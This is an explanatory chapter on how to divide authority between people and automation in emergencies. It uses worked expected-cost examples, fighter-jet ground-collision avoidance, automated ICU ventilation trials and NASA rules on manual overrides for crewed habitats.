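A longer time to harm raises h, because a person with more time is more likely to respond correctly, and so it reduces the machine's advantage. For the leaking module, the two sides of the rule balance when h is about 0.89. If the crew are more reliable than that, they should decide, even though the machine fails in only one of every hundred real emergencies. Once h exceeds 1 − m, the person is better than the machine in both real and false emergencies, and no values of L and F justify letting the machine act first.

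### Rare emergencies make most alarms false

People tend to guess q from the quality of the detector, and this can make the guess wildly wrong. Consider a detector that catches 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If a real emergency is present in one check out of 10,000, a million checks contain:

- 100 real emergencies, of which the detector catches 99
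- 999,900 checks with nothing wrong, of which 9,999 set off a false alarm

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, so q is about 1%, even though the detector is right 99% of the time both when there is an emergency and when there isn't. If it checks once an hour, the crew face a real emergency about every 14 months and a false alarm roughly every four days.

When q is 1%, the left side of the rule falls to about 4 and the right side rises to about 45, so the machine should no longer seal the leaking module in response to that alarm. With the same rate of emergencies, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,300 to reach the q of 0.3 in the first example.

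Adding a second detector is often an easier way to raise q. If the machine acts only when both detectors agree, and their errors are independent, q rises to about 50%. That is high enough for the machine to seal the module, but not quite high enough for it to release the gas (193 against 227). Independence is a strong assumption, however. Two smoke detectors in the same air duct may both respond to the same cloud of dust, in which case the second hardly raises q at all.

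### Advice, consent, veto and report

The designer can choose from several arrangements on the ten-level scale between a machine that acts on every alarm and one that leaves every response to people. Four of them matter most here.

With advice, the machine recommends an action and a person carries it out. To avoid mid-air collisions, for example, a warning system on airliners tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they should begin within five seconds unless they are sure that the instruction is wrong. This lets a person reject a bad recommendation, but relies on them to carry out a good one correctly. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots began to climb as soon as a ground-proximity warning sounded, but forgot that the speed brakes on the wings were still extended. Inagaki believes the aircraft would have cleared the terrain if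 automation had retracted them.

When consent is required, the machine prepares the whole action and waits for approval. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard defence system, has a mode in which it automatically does everything up to the launch of a weapon, but an operator must press the fire button. It also has a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the operator too little time to do so.

With a veto, the machine announces the action and goes ahead unless someone stops it. In the last arrangement, the machine acts at once and then reports it, as the space station's software did when it stopped the fans after the ammonia alarm.

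Consent is a form of "person decides" in the rule, with a better h because approving is quicker than doing. A veto needs a separate calculation. Suppose that the crew use the veto to cancel half of the false alarms, but also wrongly cancel 2% of the real ones, and that the wait does no harm. These figures are as hypothetical as the others. The average costs per alarm are then:

| Arrangement | Sealing a leaking module (F = 50) | Releasing gas (F = 500) |
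|---|---|---|
| Machine acts at once | 38 | 353 |
| Person decides | 124 | 155 |
| Machine acts unless vetoed | 26 | 184 |

The veto is the best option for the module but not for the gas. If the delay makes another 5% of real leaks unstoppable, the veto is no longer the best option for the module either, because its loss is then 41, slightly more than the loss from acting at once.

Consent and veto differ most when the whole crew sleeps through the request. The loss per alarm is then 300 under consent but 38 under a veto, the same as under immediate action. A crew might therefore use consent for a function by day and a veto at night.

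A 2001 simulation by Inagaki and two colleagues provides some evidence for veto schemes. They modelled operators and automation carrying out the procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, and compared consent, veto and act-then-report across a range of assumed reliabilities for both. The veto scheme had the shortest average time to finish the sequence, but act-then-report put the least mental load on the simulated operators. The best scheme for this procedure therefore depended on whether the designer wanted to minimise time or mental load.

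### Billings and Inagaki on final authority

When a person has only a veto, or the system is more automatic than that, the machine can begin an action that nobody has approved. In 1997 Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, defended the principle that a human operator must remain the final authority and that only the operator may decide when a function passes to the machine or back. Inagaki reads these arrangements as breaking that principle.

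Billings argued that pilots must be in command of the flight because they answer for its safety, and that they cannot be in command of automation that takes control on its own. Such automation also adds to the crew's work. Computers fail through broken hardware, faulty software or bad data, so if a computer can take control at any time, the crew have to keep watching it for mistakes.

The main weakness of giving a person authority over automation is that they may be unable to exercise it. William Rouse, an engineer who worked on adaptive cockpits in the 1970s, noticed that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise the machine could probably have done the task alone. Laboratory experiments partly support him. In one, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to.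 In another, letting people choose worked less well than letting the computer choose when the workload could jump without warning. But other experiments favoured human choice, including one in which participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to hand over a tracking task.

Inagaki's own case rests on a mathematical model of an aircraft take-off. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and continue if it is above. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, choose and begin to brake. The model assumes that:

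- the sensor can give a false alert
- the pilot may misread the situation, or hesitate because it is unclear
- wrong and late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation

Inagaki then compares the expected loss under human and computer authority. Far below V1, the pilot should decide because there is time to judge whether the alert is genuine. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because a late attempt to stop can be worse than either stopping promptly or continuing the takeoff. Between the two, who should decide depends on the details. The model therefore supports neither full automation nor permanent human authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue more broadly in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether humans must have final authority depends on context, and they use probability theory to argue for letting the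 machine initiate the trade of authority.

Inagaki, Takae and Neville Moray found in experiments that trading authority led to more accurate decisions than improving the display alone. The improved display showed "Go" or "Abort", so the pilot did not have to interpret "Engine failure". Inagaki accepts that permanent human authority would need such a display.

This is a good argument against an absolute principle, but it depends on the probabilities and losses in the model being right, and real take-offs have complications that are hard to model. Inagaki himself notes that a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Shifting authority with circumstances also creates a new way to fail, because people have to know who or what holds it. Inagaki describes an operator who mistakes the condition that triggered the automation for a slightly different one and is then surprised by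 what the automation does. V1 is at least a single number that the crew calculate before every flight. A habitat would need an equally clear boundary, such as a cabin pressure or a countdown that everyone can see.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "final". A crew can let the machine act first while deciding in advance which actions it may begin and keeping the power to stop them. Billings' argument from responsibility seems compatible with this arrangement, but is harder to reconcile with a machine that nobody can stop. A veto also does not protect a person who is unconscious.

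### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best real-world evidence on this question comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

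Warnings alone had not been enough. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warning systems were prone to false alarms, a disoriented pilot might misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could do nothing. In the rule's terms, h was close to zero in many of the cases that mattered.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) ranks the system's aims as doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot's mission second, and preventing collisions third. The system may manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't protect them when it is off.

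The hard part was avoiding needless pull-ups, or "nuisance fly-ups". The team used time to judge when a recovery would annoy the pilot, rather than height above the ground as in earlier designs, because the same height leaves less time in a steep dive than in a shallow descent. Lyons and colleagues describe how test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team used these tests to find the moment after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The system has to act between that moment and the point at which even the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. The engineers call this interval the nuisance budget.

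Besides keeping pilots happy, waiting raises q without requiring a better sensor. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the interval begins, so anyone still heading for the ground probably has not noticed or cannot respond. Pilots seem to have reasoned the same way. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls pilots telling him "Take me out of the loop" because, if they had only split seconds left to react, they obviously did not understand the situation.

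The system has a strong test record. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries by over 40 pilots during 22 years of work on an experimental F-16, which the system also saved from a real crash in 1995. Air Combat Command reports that the final programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. After that many consecutive successes, the true failure rate under test conditions is very probably below 0.2%. The value of m is likely to be higher in service, since the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record.

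The Air Force began using the system in 2014. Air Combat Command counted four saves by 2016, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, in its account of a report to Congress, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the latest figure, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel's F-16s will get the system. One of the pilots saved was a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student came round in time to pull harder.

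These counts come from the system's makers and users, and each depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time.

There is much less evidence on nuisance activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a late test flight that went low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, partly to check for them. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. But the official tallies count only saves, not needless fly-ups in service. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) also complain in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that researchers have paid too little attention to the problem.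 Service experience therefore provides little basis for estimating the right side of the rule. The best indirect sign is that air forces keep buying the system. It has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

A habitat designer can copy the timing of an aircraft's automatic pull-up. The machine can leave the crew in charge until the last moment at which its own action would still work, minus a margin, rather than acting at the first alarm. If a leak allows 40 minutes, the crew has most of that time to respond before a hatch closes automatically. It is harder to limit the harm from a mistake. A needless pull-up is over in seconds and leaves the pilot where they were, but a hatch that closes at the wrong moment may shut someone in with the leak.

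### Guessed numbers, shared errors and losses without a price

The rule's inputs are usually guesses, as in the analysis by Alemany and colleagues. Rare emergencies are the worst case, because a good value of h matters most in them and hardly any crew has faced one.

A designer can check which guesses matter. With the other numbers unchanged, the machine should seal the leaking module as long as q is above about 0.1, or F is below about 186. Those are comfortable margins, but errors can combine. The machine should still act if only q changes to 0.15 or only h changes to 0.8, but if both change, the person should act first (28.5 against about 38). It is therefore better to vary the guesses together than one at a time. If the answer changes within the plausible range, the calculation is not enough to decide who should act first, and a simulator trial that narrows down h may be more useful than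 further argument.

People and machines can also go wrong for the same reason. Suppose that the machine acts first and the crew step in if it fails. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.4 of real emergencies, or 0.4%. If the fault that makes the machine fail also misleads the crew, perhaps because both rely on the same broken sensor, the figure is 1% and the human back-up adds nothing. The same problem arises with false alarms, as with the misleading pressure rise during the space station's ammonia alarm. A person who sees only the data that triggered the alarm will tend to believe it, which pushes f towards 1. The right side of the rule then approaches zero, and asking for consent only delays the action. A human decision is worth waiting for only if the person has evidence that the machine did not use, such as a reading from a hand-held gauge or a view through the window.

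Better data would not settle what values to give the losses. Setting L at 1,000 and F at 50 treats 20 needless closures as being as bad as one unstopped leak. People may reasonably disagree about that, and even more about how to compare a death the machine causes with one it fails to prevent. An average also hides how bad the worst outcome is. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One sensible alternative is to set a limit on the chance of catastrophe first, then compare average losses only among the arrangements that meet it.

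The gas example fails such a test. Leaving the decision to a person is the least harmful of the three arrangements, but 12% of alarms then end in a real fire that nobody stops in time. If that is unacceptable, the designer should change the action itself, because giving the decision to the machine would only replace deaths from fire with deaths from suffocation. For example, replacing the gas with a water mist that people can survive lowers F enough for the machine to act first.

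## Letting the machine adjust within limits a person sets: ICU ventilators

The expected-cost rule suits single, drastic actions such as closing a hatch, but most life-support work consists of small corrections that keep some quantity near its target. One wrong correction usually does little harm, because the controller measures the result and can correct it. A person can therefore choose the target and the limits and let the machine make every adjustment within them without further approval.

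Intensive-care ventilators are the best-tested example of this division of control for a body function. Clinicians call it closed-loop ventilation because the ventilator adjusts its settings according to the patient's measured response. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, adjusting the settings is at about level 7 or 8, while choosing the targets stays at level 1.

### How the ventilator chooses a breath

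A ventilator has to move enough fresh air into the lungs' air sacs to remove carbon dioxide. It can do this with a few large breaths or many small ones. Large breaths stretch the lungs and can injure them. Small breaths are wasteful because part of each one only fills the windpipe and other airways, where no gas exchange occurs.

Adaptive support ventilation (ASV), a mode that the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical developed in the 1990s, picks the combination that takes the least work. The idea comes from physiologists who suggested in 1950 that the brain does the same in someone breathing unaided. The mathematics is set out by van der Staay and Chatburn (2018), in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*. If turbulence is ignored, the power needed for breathing is:

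power = (f / 2C)(M/f + D)² + (π²R / 4)(M + fD)²

Here f is the number of breaths per second, M is the fresh air that must reach the air sacs each second, and D is the dead space, the volume of the airways that exchange no gas. R is the resistance of the airways, and C is the compliance, which measures how far the lungs expand for a given pressure. The first term is the power spent stretching the lungs, which is high when breaths are few and large. The second is the power spent pushing air through the airways, which rises with the breathing rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is the best rate:

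f = [√(1 + 4π²RC × M/D) − 1] / (2π²RC)

R and C appear only as the product RC, the time constant of the lungs. This is the time the lungs take to empty by about 63%, and the ventilator can estimate it from the flow of exhaled air.

A patient whose height and sex give a predicted body weight of 60 kg has a dead space of about 132 ml, at 2.2 ml per kilogram. Suppose 6.1 litres of fresh air must reach this patient's air sacs each minute and RC is 0.58 seconds.

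- M/D is 6.1 / 0.132 = 46.2 per minute, or 0.77 per second.
- The square root is √(1 + 17.6) ≈ 4.32.
- The best rate is 3.32 / 11.45 = 0.29 breaths per second, or 17.4 per minute.
- Each breath is 6,100 / 17.4 + 132 ≈ 483 ml, or 8.0 ml per kilogram.

If the lungs empty slowly, with an RC of 1.22 seconds, the same calculation gives 12.9 breaths a minute of about 605 ml each, or 10 ml per kilogram.

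The breaths in the example are almost exactly those real patients receive. The example's time constants are medians from *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013), which followed 100 people in a French unit. Among patients making little or no breathing effort, those with normal lungs received medians of 17 breaths a minute and 8.1 ml per kilogram per breath. For those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which slows breathing out, the medians were 13 breaths a minute and 9.9 ml per kilogram.

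The second result also shows a weakness of the least-work rule. Doctors now generally aim for 6 to 8 ml per kilogram, largely because a trial in 2000 found that smaller breaths saved lives among patients with injured lungs. The rule is older than that evidence. Van der Staay and Chatburn show that a rule minimising only the first term would always set a breath of twice the dead space. For the example patient, that would mean 46 breaths a minute, each of 264 ml. The manufacturer decides what the software minimises, so people who never see the patient hold some of the authority over each breath.

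### Adding control of carbon dioxide and oxygen

With ASV alone, a clinician still has to set the total amount of air per minute. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a later version, automates that setting and the oxygen supply. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) describes the process:

1. A sensor measures carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath. The software uses the second-highest reliable reading from eight breaths to estimate the level in the blood.
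2. If the reading is above the target range, the software increases the air per minute. If it is below, the software reduces it.
3. The least-work calculation converts the new total into a rate and a breath size.
4. Meanwhile, a pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. If the reading is too low, the software raises the oxygen percentage or the pressure that holds the lungs open between breaths (PEEP). If it is dangerously low, the software immediately gives 100% oxygen and sounds an alarm.

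Once a patient starts breathing unaided, the first controller normally follows the patient's breathing rate instead of carbon dioxide.

| Function | What the clinician sets | What the machine adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing carbon dioxide | Target range, pressure limit | Air per minute, breathing rate, breath size |
| Supplying oxygen | Target range, minimum oxygen percentage, upper and lower limits for PEEP | Oxygen percentage, PEEP |
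| Coming off the ventilator | Whether to allow automatic weaning, the criteria for it, when to remove the tube | Gradual reduction of support, trials of unaided breathing |

The clinician can switch air per minute, PEEP and oxygen to manual control separately. The diagnosis the clinician selects also changes how much the machine may do. With "brain injury", PEEP becomes manual and automatic weaning is unavailable. The software also keeps following carbon dioxide even when the patient breathes unaided, because a rise in carbon dioxide can raise the pressure inside the skull.

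By default, the machine may start a trial of unaided breathing only between 8 am and 8 pm. A trial can wait until morning, so it is better to run it when more staff are likely to be nearby. In a habitat emergency, by contrast, it made sense to give the machine more authority at night, when the crew may not respond.

The clinician also has to check that the machine is controlling the right quantity. Carbon dioxide in the blood is normally 2 to 5 mmHg higher than in exhaled air, but the gap can widen in damaged lungs. Hamilton Medical gives the example of a patient whose exhaled reading is 45 mmHg, in the middle of the target range, while a blood test shows 55. To get 45 in the blood, the clinician has to lower the target range by 10 mmHg. Otherwise the controller would keep the exhaled reading on target while the patient had too much carbon dioxide in the blood.

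Two patients in Arnal and colleagues' study had this problem. Their gap widened, their blood became severely acidic, and clinicians switched off the ventilation controller for a day. The software could not have detected the error from its own sensor.

### When a sensor drops out

If the oximeter signal becomes unreliable, the automatic oxygen and PEEP controls freeze after 30 seconds and an alarm sounds. An unreliable carbon dioxide signal freezes the automatic control of air delivered per minute in the same way. The ventilator keeps delivering breaths but stops adapting the frozen settings to the patient. Staff then have to restore the signal or adjust those settings themselves.

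Freezing the settings is a sensible fallback only if someone comes soon. The emergency increase to 100% oxygen depends on the same oximeter, so the patient loses that protection along with the routine adjustments. Hamilton Medical therefore requires additional monitoring independent of the ventilator.

Sensor failures are also more likely in some of the sickest patients. Arnal and colleagues report fully automatic control for 95% of ventilation time, with no safety problems and no medical need to change to another mode. But clinicians switched off the automatic oxygen and PEEP controls for a day in seven patients because of poor oximeter readings, and five of the seven were in shock, which often reduces blood flow to the fingers. The 95% figure is therefore little guide to how hard the rest of the time was for staff. The study also had no comparison group on manual ventilation, and its team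 included the manufacturer's research department.

### The ACTiVE trial

The largest test of whether this automation helps patients is the ACTiVE trial, which ran in seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues reported it in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2025. Within about an hour of the start of ventilation, the researchers randomly assigned adults to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to manual ventilation under a protocol. They analysed 602 patients on automated ventilation and 599 on manual.

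The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as having zero days. The table adds figures from *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research.

| Outcome | Automated | Manual | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days, median | 16.7 | 16.3 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
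| Death within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.86 to 1.25) |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 days longer (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% | Not significant after correction for multiple comparisons |
| Rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% | Not significant after correction for multiple comparisons |

Automation did not increase ventilator-free days. The odds ratio was below 1, which presumably means slightly fewer such days with automation, although the medians suggest more. If that reading of the ratio is right, the upper limit of the interval is a 6% improvement in the odds. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 1.5 days, and a gain that large now looks unlikely in similar ICUs.

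Breathing quality was better with automated ventilation. The researchers sorted ventilation into zones by how well it protected the lungs, and automated ventilation had 1.5 times the odds of being in a better zone (1.43 to 1.57). The Bottom Line reports that 26.9% of the automated group was in the critical zone, compared with 45.0% of the manual group. However, only 13% of patients had enough data for this analysis, and they may not represent the rest.

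The safety results also favor automation, but only weakly. The difference in rescue treatment came mainly from turning patients face down to improve their oxygen supply. Clinicians decide when to do that, and knowing which mode each patient was on may have influenced their decisions.

Staff rarely abandoned the automated mode. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, the protocol by Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, let them change the settings at any time if they were worried about a patient. The median patient in the automated group still spent 96% of ventilation hours in the assigned mode. This shows that clinicians were willing to leave the mode on, but not how often they stepped in, because a nurse could change a target or take over one setting without leaving the mode.

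### Why earlier trials looked better

A few months earlier, the medical review organisation Cochrane had updated its review of automated weaning, the gradual removal of ventilator support. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 trials with 5,052 participants. Automated systems shortened ventilation by 24% (18% to 30%), and patients were about a quarter less likely to need the breathing tube put back in. The systems made little or no difference to deaths. The review and ACTiVE disagree even though Marcus Schultz and Frederique Paulus worked on both.

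The most likely explanation is the care given to the comparison groups. Many of the earlier trials may have compared a machine that continually checks whether a patient needs less support with staff who had no protocol for checking. The review included both protocol-based care and ordinary care without a protocol. In ACTiVE, staff tested three times a day whether patients on manual ventilation could manage with less support, and both groups had regular checks of whether the tube could come out. A good protocol may provide most of the benefit of automation, whether software or a nurse carries it out.

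The patients and machines also differed. The review covered 11 automated systems, and over a third of its trials took place in surgical units, where many patients need ventilation only briefly. Cutting 12 hours of ventilation by 24% saves about three hours, which would barely change a count of ventilator-free days. In ACTiVE, about a quarter of patients needed ventilation after a cardiac arrest and another quarter for neurological reasons. These patients often stay on a ventilator until they wake up, however well it adjusts their breathing.

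Chance also affects the results of small trials more, and striking results are easier to publish. The 51 trials behind the 24% figure averaged 77 participants each. Their results varied so much that the pooled average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular unit. Adding ACTiVE would probably not change that average much, because pooling methods give a large trial little extra weight when results differ this widely. For a well-staffed unit considering INTELLiVENT-ASV, ACTiVE is better evidence than the pooled average.

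### What the null result means for delegation

ACTiVE supports delegating the adjustments to the ventilator when clinicians still choose the targets and decide when to remove the breathing tube. Clinicians in the trial handed over most of the moment-to-moment control of breathing, and the main outcomes were not detectably worse. The timing of tube removal directly affects ventilator-free days, so even perfect adjustments might not have changed that result much.

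The trial did not show that automated ventilation is as safe as manual ventilation, so The Bottom Line's conclusion that it "establishes safety" is too strong. The interval for the death rate runs from 14% lower to 25% higher with automation. Rare software faults are even harder to rule out. Even if the software had caused no serious injury among the 602 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 200. The trial also excluded people whose oximeter readings were known to be unreliable, so it provides little evidence about how the division of authority works when measurements are poor.

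If patients do equally well with automation, saving staff time may still be reason enough to use it, though ACTiVE did not show how much time it saved. A smaller trial, *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024), compared three hours of each method in the same 53 patients. With automation, oxygenation was no better and staff made fewer manual changes, but there were more oxygen alarms and they lasted longer. Frequent alarms can make people slower to respond. Automation might save more time in hospitals with few specialists, where manual care is also likely to be worse than in ACTiVE, but the trial did not test that.

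### Fallback rules for medical devices

An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers devices that measure a body function and use the measurement to control it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends following the standard or an equivalent method. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what FDA expects from manufacturers applying to sell such a device in the United States.

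Both documents cover the device's fallback mode. The FDA's main recommendation is that nothing about this mode should make it harder for a person to take over. Designers should allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and then test whether users can do what the fallback mode requires.

The FDA's example is a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump can continue at a predetermined rate while it alerts the user and shows why the mode changed and how much drug it has already given. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given by hand. Otherwise the software might leave them out of its count and exceed a safe total.

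The FDA also suggests limits on the controller that apply even when no fault has occurred. These can cap the rate of delivery, how fast that rate changes, and the total delivered over time, including any dose to which the body has not yet responded. A ventilator, for example, should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. The device should also log mode changes and interventions by staff. This log would record how often clinicians correct the machine without switching it off, which the 96% figure from ACTiVE does not measure.

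A working controller can hide a problem. If a patient's lungs are getting worse, the software may keep raising the oxygen percentage, which keeps the oximeter reading normal and its alarm silent. Under manual control, the nurse would notice having to turn up the oxygen. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary. INTELLiVENT-ASV has an optional alarm that sounds when the oxygen percentage passes a level chosen by the clinician, but it does not limit the supply. A habitat needs the same kind of warning. Carbon dioxide might stay on target while the scrubber fans run faster every day, and an alarm on the gas alone would not sound until the fans could no longer keep up.

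The FDA gives no specific recommendations for designing controllers that use machine learning. It asks manufacturers to discuss their design and testing plans with the agency.

### Where the comparison with a habitat breaks down

In an ICU, only the clinicians can override the ventilator, and they do not depend on it for their own air. A habitat crew breathes the air that its controller regulates. ACTiVE's evidence about healthy clinicians supervising a controller may therefore not apply to a crew with headaches after a night of rising carbon dioxide.

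If a ventilator fails, clinicians can also take turns squeezing a bag by hand to ventilate the patient. A habitat crew has no manual way to clean a whole cabin's air, and its stored oxygen and chemical absorbers run out.

The time until someone responds matters just as much. Holding the last settings for a few minutes is reasonable in a staffed unit, but a habitat crew might sleep through a quiet alarm for eight hours. If an oxygen valve stayed at its last setting after an exercise session, the cabin could get too much oxygen all night, raising the risk of fire. Switching to a preset flow that matches what four resting people use would be safer, with a separate sensor to shut the valve if oxygen rose too high.

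A habitat's air usually changes much more slowly than a patient's blood, so a crew who wake to the alarm often have time to check the sensor before they decide whether to take over.

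## Designing the manual override

A crew that has checked the sensor and decided that the controller is wrong needs a manual override, which lets a person set aside an automatic action and control the system directly. The designer has to choose what the person takes over, how the command reaches the system, who may give it, how long the override lasts and what state the system enters.

### What the person takes over

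Suppose that in the 90-cubic-metre habitat, the carbon dioxide controller is running a scrubber fan too slowly. The crew could step in at four levels. (An actuator is the part that does the physical work, such as a fan, a valve or a submarine's steering fin.)

| What the crew override | What they do | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Lower the target from 0.4 to 0.3 kPa | The sensor, the controller and the fan |
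| Mode | Switch from automatic cycling to continuous running | Most of the controller, and the fan |
| Single actuator | Command the fan to full speed | The fan and the path to it |
| Whole controller | Run every fan and valve in the air system by hand | The hardware, and the crew's own instruments and attention |

Changing the setpoint takes the least work. It corrects a bad target or a known sensor error, but does nothing if the controller has stopped responding. Taking over the fan works even then, but the rest of the automation is still running. If the controller detects a falling gas level, it may slow a second scrubber to compensate and undo what the crew have done. It therefore needs a record of which actuators it no longer controls.

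A habitat should have both small overrides and one that takes over the whole controller. The smallest override that bypasses the fault is usually best, because it leaves the rest of the work to the software. If the crew don't know where the fault is, they need to take over the whole controller, and somebody then has to do all of the software's work.

An override can also give the crew control at too low a level. NASA's technical standard for human-rating, or certifying that a system is safe enough to carry people, uses a rocket engine as an example (NASA, 2023). A crew member probably couldn't operate the individual valves that control propellant flow, but could use a throttle that moves them together.

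### The path of the command

The crew can override the automation through the same software it uses, through separate electronics, or by operating a valve by hand. The 91-day chamber test at Johnson Space Center used the shared software, which is the cheapest option and gives the crew the best displays. However, one fault can disable both the controller and the override.

Suppose the controller fails in one emergency out of 100 and the override in one out of 50. If the failures are independent, both fail in one out of 5,000. If a fifth of the controller's faults also disable the override, both fail in about one out of 460. Removing every other weakness in the override would only improve that to one in 500, so money is better spent on separating the override from the controller so that fewer faults disable both.

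If the manual override has its own electronics, a fan may receive "off" from the software and "on" from the crew's panel at the same moment, so the design needs a rule for which command takes priority. The device that applies this rule should sit next to the fan, downstream of the software, and be simple enough for engineers to test completely.

A hand valve needs no code and usually no power, but someone has to reach it. A valve inside a leaking module is useless once the crew have left and closed the hatch.

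### Who may use it, for how long, and what happens next

NASA requires that both the crew and ground controllers be able to start a launch abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Far from Earth, the ground's override can only supplement the crew's. Inside the habitat, whoever is awake must be able to use the override alone when a fault leaves no time to wake a colleague.

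How long an override should last depends on what happens if everyone forgets about it. Suppose someone manually sets an oxygen valve to 1 kg an hour and goes to bed. Four people use about 0.14 kg an hour, so the remaining 0.86 kg raises the oxygen pressure by 0.73 kPa an hour. Air that starts at sea-level pressure and 21% oxygen passes 23.5% in about four and a half hours. American workplace rules classify air above that level as oxygen-enriched because things burn more readily in it. This override should expire automatically and close the valve.

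An override that holds a scrubber fan at full speed shouldn't expire on a timer. If it expired overnight, it would return the fan to the controller that the crew had just found faulty. A timer can still remind the crew that the fan is in manual mode.

The last choice is the fallback, which is what a device does between the end of automatic control and the first manual command. A valve may stay where it is, spring shut or go to a preset opening. The label "manual" doesn't indicate which, so the panel should show it before anyone turns the switch.

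### NASA's rule on overriding automation

NASA requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode or configuration, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. A catastrophic event is a death or permanent disability, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the system that could lead to one. Bayt repeats the rule for deep-space systems.

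The condition allows a designer to refuse the crew an override only because of what would happen during the change of control, not merely because the automation performs better on average. A refusal might be justified for a lander ten seconds from touchdown, which could hit the ground while the pilot was still working out its speed. The explanatory note also requires the change to be feasible, which presumably excludes vehicles too unstable for a person to fly without a computer.

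This rule seems right as far as it goes, but one problem is that designers can justify leaving out a manual override by pointing to the danger of a transition they designed badly. The programme and NASA's technical authorities, who decide how to apply the rule, should ask whether a better design would make the switch to manual safe.

The other problem is who checks during the mission whether a takeover would be catastrophic. If the software does, it can block the crew because of the same bad data that made them want to take over. It would be safer to define the exempt phases in advance, using something the crew can see for themselves, such as altitude or a countdown.

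The rule allows automation to act before the crew does. NASA also requires the launch abort system to fire by itself when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there is too little time to wait for the crew. According to Bayt, a spacecraft leaving the Moon must be able to complete its ascent without help from the crew or Earth, since the forces may temporarily incapacitate the crew. The crew may still override the automated ascent.

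### Choosing from the computer's options

Both documents define manual control of the flight path as the crew's ability to fly any path that the flight control system can physically achieve. Choosing from options that the automatic guidance presents does not count, so a pilot who can pick one of three landing sites on a screen but can't steer to a fourth doesn't have manual control.

If the guidance system has gone wrong, its list of options has probably gone wrong too, so the crew's commands must at least bypass guidance and go straight to the flight control system. An independent flight control system is more robust because it also bypasses failures in the main one.

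NASA's rule on manual control has an exception for the atmospheric part of a launch, roughly the first 100,000 feet. During that phase, the rocket has to stay within such narrow structural and thermal limits that the crew could only follow the guidance anyway. The rule also does not apply when there is nothing to steer, as under passive parachutes.

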